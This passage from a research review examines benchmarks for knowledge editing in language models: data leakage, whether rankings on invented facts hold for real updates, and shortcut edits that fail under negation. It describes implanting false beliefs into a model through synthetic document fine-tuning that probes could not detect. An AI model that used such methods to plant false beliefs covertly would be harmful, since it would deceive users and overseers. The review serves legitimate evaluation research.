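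MuSiQue's facts are real, so a newer model could have learned them without seeing the benchmark. A model can learn invented facts only from the benchmark or texts derived from it. Such material can still reach a model in many ways, because authors publish their data on public sites, print examples in papers, and adapt one another's datasets. FictionalQA's documents, questions and answers, for example, are freely available online. On some test sets in *Hubble*, one copy in the training data was enough to raise accuracy.

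Editing papers from 2026 still rely on datasets that are at least two years old. In *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on UnKEBench and on paragraphs based on MQuAKE. One of the models, Qwen3 8B, came out in 2025, a year after UnKEBench and two years after MQuAKE, so both datasets were public in time for its training. The paper's main table has no scores for the unedited models.

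The weakest results allow a rough estimate of what the model already knew. After edits with MEMIT, Qwen3 gave the false answer to only 1% of the single-fact questions based on MQuAKE, although it kept most of its general knowledge. It would probably have given more false answers if it had memorised them in training, so this result shows no sign that the false facts leaked into its training data. Qwen3 gave the expected answer to 8% of the questions that combine several facts. Since it had learned almost none of the individual facts, those answers must have come largely from guessing or prior knowledge. It scored 17% on UnKEBench's short questions, but without a pre-edit score, the edit's contribution is unknown.

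*ManiEdit*, from September 2026, avoids most of this risk by using older models. Meta gives March 2023 as the training cutoff for Llama 3 8B, which is before UnKEBench, AKEW or EditEverything existed, although CounterFact was already public. The drawback is that the results come from models far behind those people now use.

The best way to keep synthetic facts unknown to a model is to generate a new set, which the code for FictionalQA and SynthWorlds allows. Each new set needs its own blind test, because the generator model may reuse names and plots from the old set. Scores from different sets are not directly comparable, so researchers comparing a new editing method with an old one should run both on the same new set.

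A new set can also show whether the published one has leaked. If a model correctly answers 6% of the blind questions from the published set but only 1% of those from a new set made with the same code, it most likely trained on the published set.

Keeping a set private works less well for editing than for other tests. For an ordinary benchmark, the organisers can hide the questions and run each submitted model on their own computers. An editing method has to see the edit target, so the organisers would have to run the method too, which takes more work and computing. Testing commercial models also leaks the material, because the informed test sends the whole passage to the developer's servers. Researchers who want to reuse a private set should run these tests only on models they can download.

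## Whether results on synthetic facts hold for real updates

If an editing method succeeds on 300 facts about invented bridge trusts and village councils, that may not show it will work on real updates, such as this week's transfers and elections, because facts chosen for being unknown to the model also differ from real updates in other ways.

The Messi edit is typical of real updates. Inter Miami is a plausible answer, since footballers change clubs, and it fits what the model has learned about Miami and its league. But the edit has to override an association between Messi and Paris learned from years of text. An edit that gives Wellington a false twin city also has to override an old answer, but the new answer may be implausible and contradict related facts. A fact about the Tarnholt Bridge Trust can be plausible, but there is no old answer to override, and the model has learned little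 that relates to the new one.

The usual reply is that a controlled test doesn't have to resemble deployment. A researcher choosing between two methods only needs to know which is better, and unknown facts make that comparison clean. Whether this is right depends on how scores behave. The score of method $m$ on facts of kind $k$ can be written as

$$S_{mk} = \mu + a_m + b_k + c_{mk}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is the method's general advantage and $b_k$ is how easy that kind of fact is. The last term, $c_{mk}$, is how much better or worse the method does on that kind of fact than the other terms predict. If every $c_{mk}$ is zero, switching from invented to real facts moves all methods up or down together and their order stays the same. The reply therefore needs these terms to be small compared with the differences between methods. Even then it only covers rankings, and 80%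 on invented facts would not predict 80% on real ones.

### How plausibility affects an edit

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested plausibility directly by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts into four categories.

| Category | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
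| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

Each fact comes with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. This lets a researcher decide awkward consequences in advance, such as whether a year on Earth stays the same length under a new law of gravity.

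They then compared three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote. The second was AlphaEdit, applied to single-sentence versions of the claims. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with the fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers did more than ask the model for the fact. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. They also pressured it, for example by telling it that it had been fine-tuned on something false, or by having Claude argue against the fact over four turns. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers run on a model's internal states, to separate true statements from false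 ones.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one aspect of the story and leaving the rest. The prompted model used the false fact in practical tasks but tended to abandon it when challenged. Document fine-tuning did best, though less well on egregious facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the strictest probe could not distinguish any of the after-cutoff facts from true ones. It also missed three of the five before-cutoff facts, detecting only the two less plausible ones.

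Slocum and colleagues also checked whether the unedited model's probabilities predict how well a fact takes hold. They measured the probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions, and fitted a curve relating that probability to the results of document fine-tuning. For most of their tests $r^2$ was near 0.6, so prior probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well.

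This is better evidence than Jiang and colleagues' finding that MEMIT fails on improbable targets, because their improbable targets were also longer, while every fact here went through the same process. Still, 24 facts is a small sample, and an egregious fact also tends to have more consequences than one about a golfer's contract.

The results for after-cutoff facts need to be corrected for how the model answered before training. The researchers picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted the claim that they never happened. The unedited model already favoured that claim, so it scored high before any training. It also declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions about these events, compared with 20% after training, and the reported scores exclude refusals.

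A false answer about a famous subject is probably harder to implant deeply than a typical real update. This difficulty also affects some methods more than others. When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, the more plausible facts were implanted about as well as before, but success on open-ended questions about one egregious fact fell from 80% to 50%. The choice of facts in a benchmark could therefore change how this method compares with another.

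Other results support the reply. Making the documents more realistic helped much less than making them consistent and direct, and naming real institutions instead of invented ones made no difference. So synthetic text may not need to look like a real newspaper if its content is plausible.

### Edits that succeed by a shortcut

A method can also get a good score without teaching the model the fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* argues that leading methods often tie the new answer to the subject's name, largely regardless of the rest of the question. It tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100.

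One of its examples is the false fact that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. An edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the prompt ends in "is not". In another test, the model must judge whether a statement of the edited fact is true or false. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, in percent. High scores are good in the second and fourth columns and bad in the third.

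| Dataset | Gives the edit target | Gives it after "not" | Judges the edited statement true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 64.4 |
| WikiData-counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 60.9 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 32.8 |

Edits that stated what was *not* the case had a similar effect. After these edits, Llama answered the plain CounterFact questions with the edit target 81.5% of the time. The drop in the true-or-false test was larger for Qwen 2.5, which judged between 14% and 49% of the edited statements true after MEMIT edits.

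Such failures are likely because these methods change what the model retrieves at the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux". A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at that token is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit pushes the output towards "English" in both cases, and the later layers would have to apply the negation.

The paper's claim that the methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong. On WikiData-counterfact, Llama answered fewer than 9% of the negated questions with the edit target, whichever of the nine methods was used to edit it. The tables also don't compare the edited facts with facts that the models learned in training, and a model may answer negated questions about those badly too.

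The true-or-false scores are biased by statements the model already called true before the edit. The researchers dropped these statements if the model still called them true afterward but kept them if it switched to false, so they could only lower the score. A cleaner rule would drop them all. Some true-or-false scores were still higher than the scores for producing the edit target. With the method EMMET on Qwen 2.5, the model gave only 38% of MQuAKE's edit targets but judged 74% of the statements true.

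Testing an edit on an unknown fact does not reveal whether the model learned a shortcut. Suppose the unedited model has never encountered Ilse Quennerby, and the edited model names her as the person who looked through the bridge trust's ledgers. The edit certainly caused the change, but the model might name her in reply to any question about the trust, including who did *not* look through the ledgers. The pre-edit score is zero in either case, so it can't distinguish a learned fact from a learned association between two names.

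Testing on real facts doesn't expose the problem either. ZsRE's factual questions had the worst negation results in the table. A benchmark needs questions to which the edit target is the wrong answer. Such questions are easier to write for invented subjects, because the researcher decides every fact about them.

### Real facts from after the training cutoff

Benchmarks of recent facts avoid the objection about realism, but their creators must make sure the facts are new to the model. The real updates in AKEW, a set called WikiUpdate, come from a September 2023 copy of Wikidata. For each subject and relation, Wu and colleagues compared the last object to take effect before 1 April 2021 with the latest one and kept the cases where they differed, such as the change of British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. The accompanying text is the opening of a Wikipedia article, which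 ChatGPT and then a person checked against the fact.

A single date can't suit every model. Mistral 7B came out in late 2023, long after April 2021. It gave the new answer 92% of the time with the Wikipedia text in its prompt, compared with 75% with the false paragraphs based on CounterFact. Wu and colleagues suggest that Mistral's more recent training data may be part of the reason.

*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark from the same group, sets the date separately for each model. It uses Wikidata claims that took effect after the model's cutoff and replaced a different object, such as Messi's move to Inter Miami. It pairs each claim with a version of the Wikipedia article saved after the change, so that the supporting text is new as well. The process needs no human labour, and annotators who checked a sample judged more than 96% of the answers and texts to be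 accurate.

AntiLeakBench tests models without editing them. The models answer questions with the relevant article in the prompt, and their scores commonly fell on facts from after their training cutoff. Prior knowledge thus seems to help even when the prompt contains the answer, though the later questions could also be harder. The later facts are guaranteed to be new to a model only if its stated cutoff is accurate, and stated cutoffs are unreliable.

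In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) prioritized scale over ensuring that every fact was new to the models. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 questions based on differences between copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024. But many of these changes concern old facts, such as which continent the Russian city of Krasnodar is on and who supervised the doctorate of Omar Khayyám, the medieval Persian poet and mathematician. Across the five models tested, 82% of the questions were unsolved before editing, so the models could already answer the rest.

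Specialised editing methods performed badly. In Llama 2, ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits. The accuracy of WISE, which stores edits in a separate copy of some weights, fell back to its starting level over 10,000 edits.

Looking up the edits in a memory worked far better and at most doubled the time per answer, but it barely helped with questions that combine two facts, where the system found both facts only 10% of the time. Fine-tuning with LoRA and averaging the weights after each round overtook plain fine-tuning after about 100,000 edits. Weight-editing methods collapsed, which agrees with what Yang and colleagues found after 1,000 edits in a row.

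Another approach is to pick facts that hardly anyone could guess. In *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected monthly Chinese government statistics from July 2024 to June 2025 and the 2023 and 2024 accounts of 390 listed companies. They tested five unedited models on the questions in their benchmark, CRAFT, and on those in older datasets.

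| Dataset | Lowest share answered correctly | Highest share answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-T (real changes, mostly political) | 35.5% | 76.2% |
| ZsRE | 22.5% | 52.5% |
| CRAFT, government statistics | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| CRAFT, company accounts | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The kind of fact may explain more of this than the dates do. Few models could state a monthly transport figure from 2015 either. A precise figure is excellent for showing that an edit worked, but it is connected to little else in the model, so it doesn't test much of what makes real updates difficult. Tang and colleagues partly make up for this by pairing edits. For example, after learning a company's total assets and total liabilities, the model has to work out the company's debt ratio.

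On Llama 3.1 8B, ROME succeeded on 22% of the statistics and 4% of the company figures after many edits in a row. IKE, which puts the edits in the prompt, succeeded on almost all of them but left only about 11% of unrelated common-sense answers unchanged. The researchers' own method, KEDAS, had nearly perfect efficacy and left all of those answers unchanged. It uses a filter to detect whether a question concerns an edit, and if not, the original model answers it. Both the filter and the fine-tuned component were trained on other CRAFT items, which gives KEDAS an advantage over methods that were not trained on such questions. Even so, it scored only 56% on the paired questions about companies.

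### The same methods on false and real facts

AKEW allows the most direct test of whether method rankings hold for real updates, because Wu and colleagues ran the same methods on two sets of false facts and one of real updates. These are the success rates for single facts with GPT2-XL, in percent. FT is fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights can move.

| Method | CounterFact (false) | MQuAKE-CF (false) | WikiUpdate (real) |
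|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.8 | 76.6 | 93.5 |
| FT | 97.3 | 38.3 | 5.2 |
| MEMIT | 91.7 | 64.7 | 42.6 |
| LoRA | 91.6 | 66.7 | 67.7 |
| IKE | 79.2 | 82.8 | 97.4 |

FT ranked second and IKE last on CounterFact, but on real updates IKE ranked first and FT last. FT beat LoRA by 6 points on CounterFact and trailed it by 63 points on WikiUpdate, so the $c_{mk}$ terms are large.

MQuAKE-CF's facts are as false as CounterFact's, yet it ranks the five methods in the same order as WikiUpdate. With GPT-J and Mistral included, AKEW allows 30 comparisons between pairs of methods. CounterFact agrees with WikiUpdate on the better method in 19 of them and MQuAKE-CF in 27, where chance would give 15. Falsehood therefore can't be the main reason CounterFact agrees less with WikiUpdate. The form of the test is a more likely reason, since CounterFact was designed around sentences to complete, while MQuAKE-CF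 and WikiUpdate have questions.

With paragraphs instead of single facts, the methods ranked in nearly the same order. IKE came first on all three datasets with every model, well ahead of LoRA and FT. Scores on the synthetic paragraphs did not match those on the real ones. With GPT2-XL, LoRA succeeded on 19% of the CounterFact paragraphs but only 5% of the real ones, which are longer.

In a second comparison, Tang and colleagues ran five methods on WikiData-recent, whose facts are real, and on WikiData-counterfact, making many edits in a row to Llama 3.1 8B.

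| Method | Efficacy, real | Efficacy, false | Locality, real | Locality, false | Portability, real | Portability, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEDAS | 99.8 | 98.3 | 73.9 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 77.4 |
| LTE | 99.8 | 98.3 | 52.9 | 59.3 | 74.7 | 73.4 |
| IKE | 97.4 | 91.3 | 48.8 | 53.7 | 67.2 | 61.4 |
| WISE | 68.8 | 47.1 | 94.5 | 45.4 | 43.1 | 35.0 |
| EREN | 44.4 | 23.5 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 37.5 | 22.9 |

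The methods rank in the same order on both datasets for efficacy and portability, but not for locality, where WISE goes from first to last. A researcher who wanted a method that leaves other knowledge unchanged would have drawn opposite conclusions about WISE from the two datasets, although their locality questions may differ in difficulty.

The efficacy scores are also consistent with prior knowledge. The formula $k(1-e)$ implies that already knowing some answers raises a weak method's score most. The two weakest methods scored over 20 points higher on real facts than on false ones, while the strongest scored less than 2 points higher. Llama 3.1 is newer than many of the facts in WikiData-recent, so it could probably answer some of the questions without an edit.

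These comparisons support a limited version of the reply. Efficacy rankings often stay the same when real facts replace false ones in the same question format, but locality rankings and absolute scores may change. Neither study matched its real and false facts for length, subject or fame, so neither shows how much a fact's truth itself affects the results.

### Inventing the future

Invented facts can also be made more like real updates. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this by setting their events between 2030 and 2035. Their benchmark, ParallelEvents, covers elections, sports tournaments, natural disasters, new cities and economic crises. In one event, Typhoon Kael strikes Japan and causes floods in Okinawa. A language model generated the events from the structure of real ones in Wikidata, keeping known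 details such as the venue of a scheduled tournament. Human reviewers checked that each event made sense and didn't contradict the others, and edited about 35% of the entities, such as people and places.

This design addresses much of the objection because the events are plausible, connect to real countries and institutions, and don't contradict anything that has already happened. Zheng and colleagues contrast them with a counterfactual edit that moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, which leaves unclear whether the country can enter the European football championship.

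The researchers estimated how entrenched each old fact was by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the original object. The count was at least 1,000 for 38% of the edits in MQuAKE-CF, 10% in CounterFact and 0.4% in ParallelEvents. After fine-tuning on the counterfactual edits with counts that high, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 18% of questions about related facts correctly. The researchers attribute this to the edits contradicting the old facts, but they would need a comparable score for less entrenched facts to show that.

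Methods that retrieve facts through a graph do well on counterfactual benchmarks, but they averaged 17% with 542 facts inserted at once. The models declined to answer 73% of the time, even when the relevant facts were available. Simpler in-context methods averaged 63% on Llama 3.1, so this looks like another ranking that doesn't carry over. But some refusals may be a reaction to the dates, because a model that has learned not to predict the future may decline a question about 2034 that it would have answered about 2024.

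The researchers' own method, SYNAPSE, reached 74% on the same model. It trains on generated news articles and on pairs of good and bad answers, with refusals among the bad ones. Its main weakness was exact figures, such as a typhoon's wind speed, which accounted for 64% of the cases in which IKE beat it. On counterfactual edits from a corrected version of MQuAKE, SYNAPSE correctly answered 77% of new questions affected by the edits, compared with 33% for the graph-based method GWalk, but it did worse on questions that the edits should not have affected (52% against 67%).

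The main experiments don't include real events from after the models' cutoffs, so they can't show whether success on Typhoon Kael predicts success on a real typhoon. From 2030, real elections and tournaments will also start to contradict the benchmark's events, gradually turning them into counterfactuals.

### Choosing facts to suit the question

The best material depends on what a researcher wants to find out.

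| Question | Suitable facts | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Did the edit put this information into the model? | Invented facts or precise recent figures | Include questions to which the edit target is the wrong answer |
| Can the method replace an answer the model holds firmly? | Counterfactual facts about well-known subjects | Measure the probability of both the old and the new answer first |
| Do related answers change as they should? | Recent real changes or consistent invented events | Check that the model knows the related facts |
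| How many updates can one model take? | Real changes in bulk | Report the pre-edit score, since many will be old |
| How well will the method handle next month's news? | Real events from after each model's cutoff | Collect new ones for each model |

A researcher choosing between two editing methods can sensibly start with invented facts, which are easy to produce, and then test both methods on a few hundred recent real facts in the same question format. If the methods rank differently on the real facts, the researcher should check whether length, wording or refusals explain the change before concluding that editing works differently on real facts.
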